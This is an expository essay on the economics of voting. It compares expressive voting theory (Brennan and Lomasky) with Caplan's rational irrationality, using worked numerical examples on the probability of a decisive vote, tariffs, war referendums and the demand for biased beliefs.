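# Rational irrationality and expressive voting: do voters believe that feel-good policies work?

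## Why one vote gives little reason to think about policy

Expressive voting and rational irrationality are two theories of why people vote for policies that work badly by the voters' own standards. The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky developed the theory of expressive voting, in which people vote because showing support is satisfying. The economist Bryan Caplan developed the theory of rational irrationality, in which people hold false beliefs about policy because the beliefs are pleasant and holding them does the believer almost no harm. Both theories start from the fact that a single vote hardly ever decides an election.

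Suppose a referendum proposes a tariff, a tax on imported goods, that would raise prices and leave each voter about $1,000 poorer. One voter likes the sound of protecting the country's workers and votes yes. Caplan reads Brennan and Lomasky as saying that this voter knows the tariff will do harm and supports it anyway, whereas in his own theory the voter sincerely believes that it will make the country richer. In both accounts the tariff is a feel-good policy, pleasant to support but bad in its effects, and the voter votes yes, so counting votes cannot settle which theory is right.

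### What a wrong vote costs the voter

Decisiveness, p, is the probability that one person's vote changes the outcome. Material cost, D, is what the voter loses if the worse policy passes, here $1,000. Voting for the tariff costs the voter money only if that vote changes the outcome, so the expected cost is pD. If p is one in ten million, pD is $1,000 divided by ten million, or a hundredth of a cent.

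Single votes have decided too few large elections for anyone to estimate p by counting cases, so statisticians use forecasts instead. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, showed how a forecasting model can use real election data to estimate the probability of an event with no precedent. The estimate takes two steps for American presidential elections, because voters choose the president state by state. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, multiplied the probability that a candidate needs a given state to win by the probability that the vote there is tied if the state is needed. A week before the 2008 election, this gave about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote counted most, and 1 in 60 million for the average voter. For 2016, Gelman (2016) reported 1 in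 a million in New Hampshire and Colorado, and practically zero in one-sided states such as Wyoming and Oklahoma.

A referendum is simpler, because the side with more votes wins. For such contests, the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Casting the Decisive Vote* (2023), derived a lower bound on p that needs almost no data. Let n be the number of other voters and u the underdog's chance of winning. Ord assumes only that the forecast of the vote share has a single peak. The peak is either at 50% or on one side of it, and on the opposite side the probabilities never fall as the vote share approaches 50%. That opposite side covers about n/2 possible results with a combined probability of at least u, so their average probability is at least 2u/n. A tie is the result nearest 50%, so it is at least as probable as the average. This makes p at least 2u/n, or 1/n in an even race.

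| Contest | p | Expected cost of a wrong vote when D is $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Referendum, 10,000 voters, even race (Ord's floor) | 1 in 10,000 | 10 cents |
| Presidential election 2016, New Hampshire or Colorado | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 cent |
| Referendum, 10 million voters, even race (Ord's floor) | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 cent |
| Presidential election 2008, average US voter | 1 in 60 million | 0.0017 cent |
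| Referendum, 10 million voters, underdog has a 1% chance (Ord's floor) | 1 in 500 million | 0.0002 cent |

The chance that one vote decides an election depends as much on how close the race is as on how many people vote. Gelman notes in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) that 15 to 20 million Californians vote for president, but the chance of a tie there is far below 1 in 20 million because everyone knows who will win the state.

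The philosopher Jason Brennan (not the Brennan who co-wrote the expressive theory) arrived at a much smaller chance for a presidential election, about 1 in 10 to the power of 2,659. Ord explains that this number comes from a model in which every other voter backs candidate A with the same known probability, say 50.5%. In a large electorate, such a model predicts the vote share almost exactly, so a tie becomes almost impossible. If the probability is exactly 50%, the same model makes a tie far too likely, roughly 1 in the square root of the number of voters. Nobody knows the vote share that precisely in advance. The tiny figure is also hard to square with the 1985 election in the Australian state of Victoria, where some 2.5 million people voted and a single vote settled control of the upper house. The sensible range for a contested national vote is one in some millions to one in some hundreds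 of millions. Anywhere in that range, the tariff voter's $1,000 multiplied by the chance of casting the deciding vote is less than a cent.

### Turnout and ignorance

Economists call it instrumental voting when a person votes in order to change the outcome. A purely self-interested person with only this motive would not vote. If the trip to the polling station takes $10 worth of time, it costs a hundred thousand times what the voter can expect to save by voting against the tariff. Yet tens of millions of people vote. This is the paradox of turnout, which goes back to Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957).

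Downs applied the same reasoning to knowledge. In a passage reprinted by the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2017), he writes that the individual's vote "is lost in a sea of other votes". If everybody else is well informed, a voter enjoys good government without studying, and if the others are badly informed, one person's study will not change the result. Studying trade policy takes up evenings and has an expected return of a fraction of a cent, so the voter doesn't do it. Not gathering information because the time and effort outweigh the personal benefit is called rational ignorance.

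Voters do know very little. In *Deliberative Democracy and Political Ignorance* (2010), the legal scholar Ilya Somin cites a December 2003 poll in which almost 70% of Americans did not know that Congress had just passed a prescription-drug benefit, the largest new domestic programme in decades. Somin also notes, in Cato Unbound's *Why (Most) Political Ignorance is Rational and Why it Matters* (2013), that two-thirds of the public did not know in 2010 that the economy had grown over the previous year, though most called the economy the most important issue of the election.

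In *Ignorance, Yes. Rational, No* (Cato Unbound, 2013), the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman denies that a small p explains voters' ignorance. Voters can economise on information for Downs's reason only if they are aware that one vote is unlikely to matter, and Friedman finds no sign that they are: 70% of American voters say that their vote "really matters", and 89% say that influencing policy was a very or somewhat important reason for having voted. Friedman argues instead that voters think politics is simple and that they already know enough.

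Somin replies that voters need only a rough sense that the odds are long, much as people traded to mutual advantage long before economists had a theory of it. He argues that the same people would study hard if they sat on a small committee choosing the president. In *Why Ignorant Voting is Rational* (Cato Unbound, 2013), he adds that they already take more trouble over buying a car or a laptop than over voting. The committee is only a thought experiment, and car buyers not only decide the outcome but also soon find out if the car is bad. Still, Friedman's polls are weak evidence on the other side. Someone can say that a vote "really matters" without having a number in mind, so that answer is about as consistent with a p of one in ten million as with a p of one in ten.

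### Why ignorance was not enough

Ignorance on this scale need not produce bad policy. Suppose 1,000 people vote on the tariff, and 100 of them have studied it and vote no. The other 900 know nothing and choose at random, so about 450 vote each way. The tariff fails by about 550 to 450, and the informed tenth of voters has in effect made the right decision for everyone. Because random errors cancel out, many economists regarded voter ignorance as fairly harmless.

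The result depends on the errors being random. If the 900 lean 60 to 40 towards the tariff because blaming foreigners appeals to them, 540 vote for it. The other 360 and the 100 who studied cast only 460 votes against it, so the tariff passes. Adding voters with the same lean does not help, because the shared error grows in proportion to the electorate.

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, a 2006 essay for Cato Unbound, Caplan argues that voters tend to share the same errors. In a survey that put the same questions to economists and the public, 47% of non-economists called "too many immigrants" a major reason why the economy was not doing better, while 80% of economists said it was no reason at all. This comparison assumes that the economists are right, and a sceptic may suspect that prejudice or comfortable incomes bias them. When Caplan adjusted for income, job security, gender and race,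 the gap shrank only mildly, and adjusting for party and ideology made it slightly wider. These adjustments cannot rule out that economists as a group are wrong, but some beliefs can be checked without relying on experts. In another survey, 41% of Americans placed foreign aid among the two biggest items in the federal budget, and only 14% placed Social Security there.

Rational ignorance has trouble explaining this pattern. People who haven't studied tariffs because it isn't worth the effort should have no firm opinion about them. Caplan points out that people instead drift to the same false answers, hold them with confidence and get angry when contradicted. Friedman rejects most of Caplan's approach but runs into the same difficulty. In *Three Concluding Points on Rational Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2013), he argues that anyone who expects a great benefit from one side's victory must already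 think they know enough to judge. So something besides a lack of information has to push votes in a common direction. Voters might enjoy supporting the tariff, which would affect their votes whatever they believed, or they might enjoy believing that it works, which would change their beliefs.

### Voters who care about everyone

Both explanations rely on pD being close to zero, and so far D has covered only the voter's own loss. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan challenged this in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), arguing that many voters also care about other people and that larger elections affect more people. One of the three summarized the argument in a Naked Capitalism post, *Voting is Rational After All* (2008): as the electorate grows, p shrinks roughly in proportion, but the total benefit to society grows in proportion to the population, so their product stays roughly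 constant.

Suppose that the country has ten million people, that all of them vote, and that the tariff costs each of them $1,000. The total loss is $10 billion, so with a p of one in ten million, the expected social cost of a wrong vote is $1,000. A voter who values a stranger's dollar at a thousandth of their own has about $1 at stake, ten thousand times what a purely selfish voter has at stake. In a country ten times as large, p falls to a tenth and the total loss rises tenfold, so the stake is still $1. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan add that turnout stabilizes itself, because a tie becomes more likely when fewer people vote, which gives those who stayed home more reason to vote.

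This argument does not change the selfish calculation. Gelman (2008) agrees that it is irrational to vote in the hope of a $300 tax cut for oneself. But the argument shows that an unselfish voter may have a real stake, whose size depends on how concern for strangers adds up. Somin once did a similar calculation for a nation of 300 million, with a gain of $5,000 a head, a p of one in 100 million and the same weight of a thousandth. The expected benefit came to $15, or $5 after subtracting $10 for the trouble of voting. A post on the legal blog Volokh Conspiracy objected that these numbers make the better candidate's victory worth $1.5 billion to each voter, and suggested $5,000 to $50,000 as a more believable figure. At $50,000, the expected benefit falls to a twentieth of a cent. The objection is a good one, because hardly anyone's sympathy for strangers keeps rising in proportion to their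 number, and without that proportionality pD no longer stays constant as the country grows.

Another contributor to the Volokh Conspiracy argued that a tied vote would be evidence that the two candidates are almost equally good, so breaking the tie would be worth very little. The argument holds if voters err independently. But if half the country backs the tariff because of a shared bias, a tie is almost no evidence of whether the tariff is good.

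Somin's main reply is that caring about others can make it worthwhile to vote, but not to study policy. Voting takes an hour, whereas learning enough about trade to judge a tariff takes many. In *Deliberative Democracy and Political Ignorance*, Somin extends this even to a perfect altruist, who he says would do more good by giving the time or money to charity. That looks too strong, because someone who values strangers' money as much as their own has $1,000 at stake in the tariff vote, which would justify a good deal of reading. Somin is right about the mild altruist, who has $1 at stake. That dollar must also be multiplied by the chance that studying would change the person's vote, so if the chance is one in five, the reading is worth 20 cents.

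Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan's argument also holds when the voter is wrong about the benefit. According to the Naked Capitalism post, which cites Caplan, the social benefit can determine how people vote even if they misjudge it. Caplan holds that voters are mostly unselfish and support whatever they think is best for society. A voter who cares about the country but is wrong about the tariff therefore has a reason to turn out and vote for it, and if votes count for enough to do good, bad votes do real harm, as the blog 200-Proof Liberals (2020) observes. That harm falls almost entirely on other people. The voter pays the same $1,000 as everyone else if the tariff passes, and in nearly every case would have paid it however they voted. For a mild altruist, then, the pleasure of supporting the tariff, or of believing in it, may have to outweigh something like a dollar instead of a hundredth of a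 cent.

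## Expressive voting: supporting a policy for the sake of supporting it

When a wrong vote costs the voter a hundredth of a cent, a very small pleasure can settle how that person votes. The economist Gordon Tullock applied this to generosity in *The Charity of the Uncharitable* (1971, reprinted 1983). Someone who wants to feel charitable without giving much away could make a private gift of $100, which costs $100, or vote for a $100 tax on everyone, with the money going to the poor. The vote costs $100 times the chance that it decides the outcome, or a thousandth of a cent if that chance is one in ten million. People who wouldn't make the gift may therefore vote for the tax. Hamlin and Jennings (2011) point out in *Expressive Political Behaviour* that these voters need not care about the poor at all, because the vote is a cheap way to appear charitable.

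Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky built a general theory of voting on this idea, first in a 1985 article and then in their book *Democracy and Decision* (1993). In the article, they described voting as "an outlet for one's moral sentiments" (quoted in Hudelson 1987, *A Note on the Empirical Adequacy of the Expressive Theory of Voting*). In the book's second chapter, *The logic of electoral choice*, they complain that their fellow economists had applied the logic of market choice to elections "without amendment", treating a vote like a purchase. The chapter opens with a remark by the economist Amartya Sen that people may simply enjoy voting, in which case a vote for x no longer shows that the voter prefers x.

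Expressive voting is usually compared to supporting a sports team. Brennan and Hamlin (1998), in *Expressive voting and electoral equilibrium*, describe a vote as a show of support, "rather like cheering at a football match". Hamlin and Jennings think this comparison explains why people bother to express support, but not why anyone would support the wrong side. No Manchester United fan cheers for the opposition just because cheering won't change the result. Brennan and Lomasky's other comparison, with talk at a dinner party, explains this better. The tariff voter is more like a dinner guest, who may praise a policy they would never choose if the decision were theirs, since nothing depends on what they say.

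### When the pleasure outweighs the expected cost

Caplan, in *Expressive Voting*, a set of lecture notes on the book, gives the decision rule. A vote for a policy is worth p times the value of the policy to the voter, plus the satisfaction of voting for it. The satisfaction arrives whichever side wins, so p does not multiply it. The voter supports the tariff if

p × (value of the tariff) + (satisfaction of voting yes) > p × (value of no tariff) + (satisfaction of voting no).

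Suppose voting no gives no satisfaction, and let E, the expressive benefit, be the satisfaction from voting yes. Let D be the value of no tariff minus the value of the tariff. Rearranging gives the rule that a voter votes yes when E > pD.

Suppose voting for the tariff is worth $2 to a voter as a gesture of solidarity with the country's workers, and the tariff would cost them $1,000. Brennan and Lomasky divide such a choice into three cases, according to how everyone else votes.

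| The other voters | Payoff from voting yes | Payoff from voting no |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the tariff | −$998 | −$1,000 |
| Majority against the tariff | $2 | $0 |
| Exact tie | −$998 | $0 |

Voting yes is better by $2 when the others have already decided the matter and worse by $998 when they tie. Since a tie has probability p, the average advantage of voting yes is 2(1 − p) − 998p, or 2 − 1,000p, which is positive as long as p is below 1 in 500. On a committee where the voter has a 1 in 100 chance of deciding, the expected cost is $10, so the voter opposes the tariff. In a town of 10,000 with an even race, the expected cost is about ten cents, so the same voter supports the tariff.

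The $2 is an invented figure, but almost any figure would give the same result for a selfish voter in a national referendum. The size of E matters more for altruists. With about a dollar at stake, the mild altruist votes yes if the pleasure is worth $2 but not if it is worth 50 cents. The perfect altruist, with $1,000 at stake, votes no in either case. So the theory applies to most voters only if their concern for strangers is fairly modest or they value the gesture highly.

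### A change in price

This argument works even if people don't change or become less rational when they vote. A diner who orders chicken gets chicken, so p, the probability that a choice decides the outcome, is close to 1, and the diner gives up a dollar's worth of expression for a dollar's worth of food. In an election, Caplan notes, a voter would give up $1 of expression only for $1/p of material benefit, which is $1 million when p is one in a million. Few people would pay $1,000 extra for a car because they liked the salesman. But when p is 1 in 100,000, a voter who values a politician's smile at more than a penny will choose that politician over a rival whose policies are worth $1,000 more to the voter.

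Geoffrey Brennan (2008), in *Psychological dimensions in voter choice*, treats this change in relative prices as the core of the theory. His two psychological assumptions are that people have views on matters they barely control and that they want to express them. Such views then weigh more heavily in elections than in markets "by a factor of many thousands". He argues that anyone who denies that voters and consumers behave differently must hold that what people like to express almost always matches what benefits them. Nobody, he says, has offered direct evidence for that.

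A single vote is so unlikely to change the outcome that people will probably vote for what they enjoy supporting. That alone doesn't show that expressive voting leads to bad policy, which also depends on how often people enjoy supporting things that harm them. If voters found free trade as stirring as protectionism, expressive voting would produce rather good trade policy.

In his lecture notes, Caplan reports a more basic objection from his colleagues Robin Hanson and Tyler Cowen. Nobody feels like a great person after giving a penny to charity, so it is unclear why anyone should after casting a vote that costs them less than a penny in expectation. The satisfaction may also shrink with the chance of making a difference. If it shrinks in proportion, so that E = kp for some constant k, the rule E > pD becomes kp > pD, and p cancels out. The voter then compares k with D as if deciding alone,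 and the size of the electorate has no effect.

Caplan's answer relies on introspection, which is weak evidence. He finds it more plausible that people do not discount their satisfaction this way. Hamlin and Jennings mention a case that is better evidence, the football fan who cheers at the television even though the cheering cannot help the team. So people get at least some expressive pleasure even when p is zero. It is harder to judge whether they would still get it from a gesture that would leave them worse off if it worked, since the fan wants the team to win anyway.

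### Voting for a war that nobody would choose

Brennan and Lomasky's best-known example is about war. At a time of international tension, one candidate offers appeasement because war would kill many people and cost a lot of money. The other stands for national honour and will not let foreigners push the country around. Brennan and Lomasky suppose that few voters would choose war after carefully weighing how it would help and harm themselves and the people they care about. Most people, after all, swallow their pride and walk away from a fight that might kill someone. But one vote will not cause or prevent the war, so a voter has no reason to make that calculation and can use the vote to show patriotism.

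In Caplan's numerical version, the voters decide on war in a referendum. Voting yes makes each of them feel like a brave patriot, which is worth $100, and the war would cost each of them $100,000. They vote yes if p is below 1 in 1,000. Since the voters are alike, they all vote yes, and each ends up $99,900 worse off. A voter who switched to no would lose the $100 of patriotic feeling and still get the war. Caplan compares these voters to drivers who get the whole benefit of a dirty car but bear only a tiny share of the harm from its exhaust.

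In *Consensus, efficiency, and contractarian justification*, a later chapter of the book, Brennan and Lomasky argue that the problem remains even if a proposal needs everyone's consent. This extension is less worrying, because if one no vote can block the war, a voter who expects everybody else to vote yes will see their own vote as decisive and refuse. Only people who expect somebody else to refuse can vote yes without expecting their vote to matter, and if they are right, there is no war. Under majority rule, the war can go ahead even when voters are right that their own votes won't change the outcome.

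The same mechanism produces both the charitable tax and the war. *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2019), a Cafe Hayek blog post, reprints a passage of the book predicting that when voters give up almost nothing by voting, they will be encouraged towards "extremes of expression, both altruistic and malicious". Brennan and Lomasky suspect that the secret ballot favours malice. Economic sanctions may be a milder example. According to Hamlin and Jennings, Kaempfer and Lowenberg argue that most citizens of a country imposing sanctions gain only the satisfaction of taking a stand. The sanctions can cost those citizens a lot, and may even strengthen the government they target if its people unite behind it.

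### What voters express

So far E could be any pleasure, but Hamlin and Jennings try to define it more narrowly. They reserve the word "expressive" for benefits that come from the meaning of an act, which excludes the pleasure of eating a favourite fruit. They divide theories of expressive choice by whether the act expresses who the person is, what the person thinks is right, or what social pressure and illusion have led the person to support.

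Schuessler's *A Logic of Expressive Choice* (2000, reissued 2020) is about identity. On Hamlin and Jennings's account of the book, people vote for a candidate partly to belong with that candidate's other voters. A tiny group is not worth joining, and membership means less in a huge one. The value of a vote therefore depends on how others vote, which can produce bandwagons. Schuessler's approach also gives parties a reason to campaign negatively, since damaging a rival's reputation makes its voters a less attractive group to join. If every party does this, lukewarm supporters stay at home and committed partisans make up more of those who vote. In the tariff example, E would depend less on the tariff itself than on who else supports it.

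The desire to express moral views can explain how Tullock's taxpayers vote, but it can also improve government. Brennan and Hamlin argue that people voting for a representative may enjoy supporting someone honest or able, so that parliaments contain better people than a random draw from the population would. The political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook had earlier proposed that people vote to honour a civic duty. Duty can explain why people turn out, but not why they support feel-good policies, because it gives them no reason to vote yes instead of no.

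People under social pressure may not mean what they express. Hamlin and Jennings cite Timur Kuran's work on Eastern Europe before 1989, where people publicly supported regimes they privately disliked, and support collapsed once others stopped pretending. A secret ballot protects voters from such pressure but also removes their audience. Hamlin and Jennings reply that voters can be their own audience, like donors who enjoy the warm glow of giving. Someone who praises the tariff to friends may also want to vote for it to avoid feeling like a hypocrite. Hamlin and Jennings include Caplan's rational irrationality among the cases in which voters are their own audience, as a relative of expressive voting that involves choosing one's beliefs.

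Anger and hostility can fall under any of these headings. In a primary or a referendum, voting against somebody can be as satisfying as voting for something, which is why writers on expressive voting compare it to booing as well as cheering.

### Why the number of voters matters

According to the low-cost theory of expressive voting, people vote expressively more often as p falls, because they then give up less by doing so. Hamlin and Jennings trace the general idea to the economist Gebhard Kirchgässner's work on low-cost decisions. Kirchgässner compared voters with judges. A judge's ruling matters greatly to other people and hardly at all to the judge, while a single vote hardly matters to anyone, although all the votes together matter to everyone.

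Hamlin and Jennings illustrate the theory with a committee member who would choose X on material grounds and Y on expressive ones. If she decides alone, she weighs both and picks the better option overall. As the committee grows, the material grounds count for less, and beyond some size she votes for Y. But she might have picked Y even when deciding alone. In the tariff example, a voter whose pleasure is worth more than $1,000 supports the tariff at every value of p, so we can't tell that the vote is expressive by changing the size of the electorate.

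Brennan and Hamlin therefore proposed leaving constitutional questions to small, representative groups, whose members have more reason to think about consequences. Crampton and Farrant objected that a small group that was not truly representative might write rules to enrich itself. Reformers who want p to be high enough to encourage careful thought have to accept that risk.

### What the theory assumes about beliefs

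The rule E > pD does not require voters to know that feel-good policies fail, although Caplan reads the theory that way. When p is one in ten million, pD is negligible whether the voter estimates D at $1,000 or $10, or has never thought about it. A voter who wrongly expects to gain from the tariff has even less reason to oppose it.

Brennan and Lomasky's own writing fits this looser reading. The voter in their war example never works out how much harm a war would do. They also compare a person who votes to get a candidate elected to someone who steps on a crack to break his grandmother's back. Such voters misunderstand what their own votes can do, "irrespective of what they may believe they are doing". Brennan (2008) assumes only that people have views and like to express them, not that the views are correct. Replying to Caplan in Cato Unbound's *Caplan's Republic* (2006), Lomasky agrees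 that average citizens are not sober judges of evidence and that they "vent their prejudices" at the polls. This suggests he doesn't think they see clearly what a policy will do.

Econlib's *Following Their Leaders*, which discusses the economist Randall Holcombe's expressive account of democracy, suggests that voters largely fail to notice that programmes meant for the needy benefit the politically powerful, because they voted to express a wish to help and had no reason to check the results. Clark and Lee (2018), in *The Brennan–Lomasky Test of Expressive Voting*, argue that the pleasure of voting with one's group depends more on keeping the group's beliefs than on whether they are true.

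One part of the theory does seem to require some knowledge of D. Brennan and Lomasky say that none of the patriots would choose war if the decision were theirs, so they must suppose that a person with the deciding vote would recognise the harm. That person might have known about it all along, but the war example suggests that they would work it out only once it mattered. The theory thus covers both voters who knowingly support a harmful policy and voters who never ask whether the policy works. Brennan and Lomasky assume that beliefs about a policy's effects have little influence on the vote.

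### Can any vote be called expressive?

A theory that allows voters to express charity, malice, duty or belonging can explain a great many votes. Its proponents can explain a vote for the tariff by the enjoyment of supporting workers, and a vote against it by the enjoyment of supporting free trade. Hamlin and Jennings report that critics, including Donald Green and Ian Shapiro, consider such explanations tautological, because a theory with an added term for satisfaction fits any result and therefore predicts nothing.

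Strategic voting shows why the critics are suspicious. Suppose a voter likes candidate A best and C least, sees that A has no chance, and votes for B to keep C out. This vote looks meant to affect the result, but Brennan gives two expressive explanations for it. The voter may consider it frivolous to support a hopeless candidate, or may enjoy booing C more than cheering for A. Either could be true, but he offers them after the fact, and a theorist who can use both can explain almost any ballot.

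Hamlin and Jennings answer that economists already accept a wide variety of material interests, so accepting a wide variety of expressive ones should be no worse. This defence is only partial because economists can often measure money without looking at the vote, whereas they usually have to infer E from it. Predictions made in advance are more convincing. Brennan and Hamlin predicted that moderates would vote and extremists would abstain, because parties compete for the centre and leave extremists with no party they want to support. If people vote for material reasons, the reverse should happen, since moderates have little at stake in a choice between two similar parties. Greene and Nelson found evidence against the prediction: extremists were as likely to vote as moderates. Hamlin and Jennings reply that Greene and Nelson had ruled out material motives from the start, and point to a study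 by Drinkwater and Jennings that looked at motives and supported the prediction. Jennings co-wrote both that study and the reply, so an independent assessment would be useful.

Brennan and Lomasky argued that if people voted to affect the result, turnout should rise sharply in close presidential elections, because a tie becomes billions of times more likely as the race tightens. They found no consistent link between closeness and turnout since 1940, and took this as near-decisive evidence against instrumental voting. Clark and Lee accept the conclusion but not the reasoning. With 100 million voters, each equally likely to back either side, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 12,500. If voting costs someone $20, they would still need $250,000 at stake to justify it, so most people with only a material motive would stay at home in a close race too.

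The "billions" are also suspect because they come from the kind of over-precise model that Ord criticised. His own lower bound falls only fiftyfold between an even race and one in which the underdog has a 1% chance. Brennan and Lomasky add that a small rise in turnout would also fit their theory, since close matches draw bigger crowds. Only a very large rise would have counted against it, so this is a weak test.

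The low-cost theory is easier to refute. An experimenter can first have people choose alone, so that p is 1, and pick out those who reject the feel-good option. For them E must be smaller than D. These people then vote on the same question in larger and larger groups. If E does not depend on p, they should switch to the feel-good option once p drops below E/D. If they never switch, either the pleasure is negligible or it shrinks along with p, as Hanson and Cowen suspected. Laboratory experiments have tried versions of this test, with mixed results.

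*Expressive voting* (2011), a post on the blog Offsetting Behaviour, sketches an experiment in which people trade in a market and then vote on changes to its rules, with varying chances of deciding the outcome. The post notes that if people chose better when their votes were more likely to be decisive, the result would fit rational irrationality just as well as expressive voting. A voter who stops supporting a tariff when the decision becomes real may have known its cost all along, or may have stopped believing in it only when being wrong had consequences.

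## Rational irrationality: believing what is pleasant when error is free

In Caplan's theory, the pleasure comes from the belief rather than the vote. Someone who likes to think that a tariff protects the country's workers can enjoy that belief all year, and votes for the tariff because it seems like good policy. Caplan developed the model in papers from 2000 and 2001, beginning with *Rational Irrationality* (2000), and gave a fuller account in chapter 5 of his book *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), which shares its title with the earlier Cato Unbound essay. The model has two parts. First, people have preferences over beliefs, meaning that they like some more than others for reasons other than their truth. Second, false beliefs have a price.

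In 1982, George Akerlof and William Dickens modelled fully rational people who choose to be irrational to avoid cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with one's other beliefs or with what one does. For example, a worker in a dangerous job might come to believe that the job is safe. Dickens taught Caplan introductory economics, and in a 2012 Econlib post Caplan calls the model "a major influence" on his own.

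The term "rational irrationality" avoids contradiction by using "rational" in two senses. In lecture notes from 2001, Caplan separates rational action from rational belief. A belief is irrational if it departs systematically from what the evidence supports. Holding it can still be rational in the economist's sense if the believer gains more from it than they lose.

### Liking a belief

Many of Caplan's colleagues doubted that preferences over beliefs exist, or that anyone could find out whether they do. In the book, he recalls a dinner at which the economist Gary Becker scoffed at learning about preferences by asking, since you can't believe what people say, yet Becker still listened when the waiter listed the specials. Caplan starts with introspection. He likes to believe that he is right, and dislikes admitting a mistake even when it has done him no harm. He then turns to people who lost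 a political faith. Whittaker Chambers broke with Communism "slowly, reluctantly, in agony", and Arthur Koestler called the experience "emotional harakiri". Caplan also looks at which mistakes people make. He finds it suspicious that a deluded man thinks he is Napoleon rather than Napoleon's dishwasher, though the man may conceivably have had very misleading evidence.

Chambers and Koestler are extreme cases. Leaving the Communist movement could mean losing friends and a purpose in life as well as a belief, and few people care that much about tariffs. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) reviews more systematic evidence from experiments in which people learned how they compared with others in intelligence or attractiveness. The participants adjusted their opinion of themselves properly after good news but not enough after bad news. Opinions about one's own looks are more personal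 than opinions about trade policy, so the preference for pleasant beliefs is probably weaker in politics, but even a very weak preference may be enough when an error costs the voter a hundredth of a cent.

Other people's approval can make a belief more pleasant to hold. Caplan writes that people feel unpatriotic when they accept the economists' view of trade and feel like pariahs when they voice it. Lofthouse (2026) argues that moral sentiments of the kind Adam Smith described make voters' biases even more harmful than Caplan's theory predicts, but leaves testing this to future research.

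### What a false belief costs

A shopper who thinks that 50-cent oranges cost a dollar buys too few of them, but someone who accepts Bishop Ussher's claim that the earth began in 4004 BC still gets up, drives to work and eats dinner. Caplan points out that the harm from a false belief also depends on who holds it. Believing that the American Civil War came before the Revolution could ruin a history professor's reputation, but it would do most people no harm.

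Some errors do great harm, but mainly to others. Caplan imagines a mad scientist who is sure he is too brilliant to fail and releases a deadly virus. If he is immune and nobody catches him, his overconfidence does him no harm. Voters' mistakes are similar, except that each voter also suffers from everyone else's mistakes. The tariff voter's false belief therefore has the same expected cost as a wrong vote, p times $1,000.

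The price of irrationality is the expected wealth a person gives up by moving a belief further from what the evidence supports. For the same person, this price can vary greatly between subjects. In *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, a set of encyclopedia entries, Caplan describes a doctor who would like to believe that he operates just as safely when drunk. Acting on that belief would bring lawsuits and drive away patients, so he doesn't hold it. The same doctor can vote based on bad economics without fearing the consequences.

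### The demand for irrationality

Caplan's simplest numerical case, in the same entries, has a voter who gets $10 worth of pleasure from believing in protectionism and would lose $1,000 if it prevailed. The voter is better off with the belief as long as

−1,000p + 10 > 0,

which is true whenever p is below 1%. If all voters are alike, they all believe in the tariff, it passes unanimously, and each of them ends up $990 worse off. The condition is the expressive voter's rule, E > pD, with $10 in place of E, and Caplan cites Brennan and Lomasky beside it. The two theories therefore share their arithmetic and differ over whether the $10 comes from voting for the tariff or from believing in it.

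Irrationality also comes in degrees, measured by the distance between what a person believes and the unbiased belief. Caplan therefore draws a demand curve for irrationality, with its amount on the horizontal axis and its price on the vertical axis. As the price falls, people choose more of it.

An invented example shows how this works. Let x be a voter's bias. It is 0 for someone who sees that the tariff will do harm and 1 for someone who is sure that the full tariff is best. Suppose that a voter with the deciding vote would choose a tariff in proportion to x, so that a bias of a half leads to half a tariff and a loss of $500. The loss is then 1,000x dollars. Suppose also that the belief gives pleasure worth 10x − 5x² dollars, so that each step towards full bias is less enjoyable than the one before. The voter chooses x to make

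10x − 5x² − 1,000px

as large as possible. A little more bias adds pleasure at a rate of 10 − 10x dollars per unit and adds expected cost at a rate of 1,000p dollars per unit, which is the price of irrationality. The voter stops where the two are equal, at

x = 1 − 100p.

If p is 1 in 200, the price is $5 and the voter chooses a bias of 0.5, which gives $3.75 of pleasure at an expected cost of $2.50. Full bias would give $5 of pleasure but also cost $5, so it would be no better than an accurate belief about the tariff. Once p reaches 1 in 100, even a slight bias costs at least as much as the pleasure it gives, so the voter chooses a bias of zero. In a national referendum where p is one in ten million, the bias is 0.99999.

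If the price were zero, the voter would choose a bias of 1, the point at which more bias would add no more pleasure. Caplan calls this the satiation point, and compares the voter to a diner at an all-you-can-eat buffet who stops only when he cannot bear another bite. So bias can have a limit even when it is free. A protectionist may believe that tariffs make the country richer, but probably doesn't believe that they cure illness, because that idea has no particular appeal. Someone who gets no pleasure from believing in protectionism has a satiation point of zero and will not believe in it even when the price is zero.

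Voters who care more about other people have more to lose from biased beliefs, so they choose less bias. In this example, the mild altruist, who has about $1 at stake in a national referendum, would choose a bias of 0.9, while the perfect altruist, with $1,000 at stake, would choose no bias.

### Careful shoppers, careless voters

Economists usually assume that people want no irrationality, whatever its price. Caplan calls this neoclassical demand, and its curve runs along the vertical axis. He calls demand near-neoclassical when the curve leaves the axis only at prices close to zero. A person with this kind of demand appears fully rational in markets, where mistakes cost money, but not in elections.

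To see how small the difference can be, suppose a second voter gets a thousandth as much pleasure as the first from any given bias. Full bias is worth half a cent to this voter instead of $5, so this voter chooses a bias of 1 − 100,000p, or zero if that is negative.

| Situation | p | Price per unit of bias | Bias if full bias is worth $5 | Bias if full bias is worth half a cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
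| Deciding alone | 1 | $1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Committee | 1 in 100 | $10 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger committee | 1 in 200 | $5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Town referendum, 10,000 voters, even race | 1 in 10,000 | 10 cents | 0.99 | 0 |
| Contest with the odds of New Hampshire in 2016 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 cent | 0.9999 | 0.9 |
| National referendum, 10 million voters, even race | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 cent | 0.99999 | 0.99 |

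The second voter would judge the tariff accurately in a town referendum, but is almost completely biased in a national one. An economist who watched this person shop, work and invest would see no sign of irrationality. Caplan thinks near-neoclassical demand departs so little from the standard assumption that economists would have to be "awfully dogmatic" to rule it out. In the 2000 paper, he uses the same idea to argue that the dispute between economists who assume rationality and those who study bias is about how much wealth people would give up for a pleasant belief.

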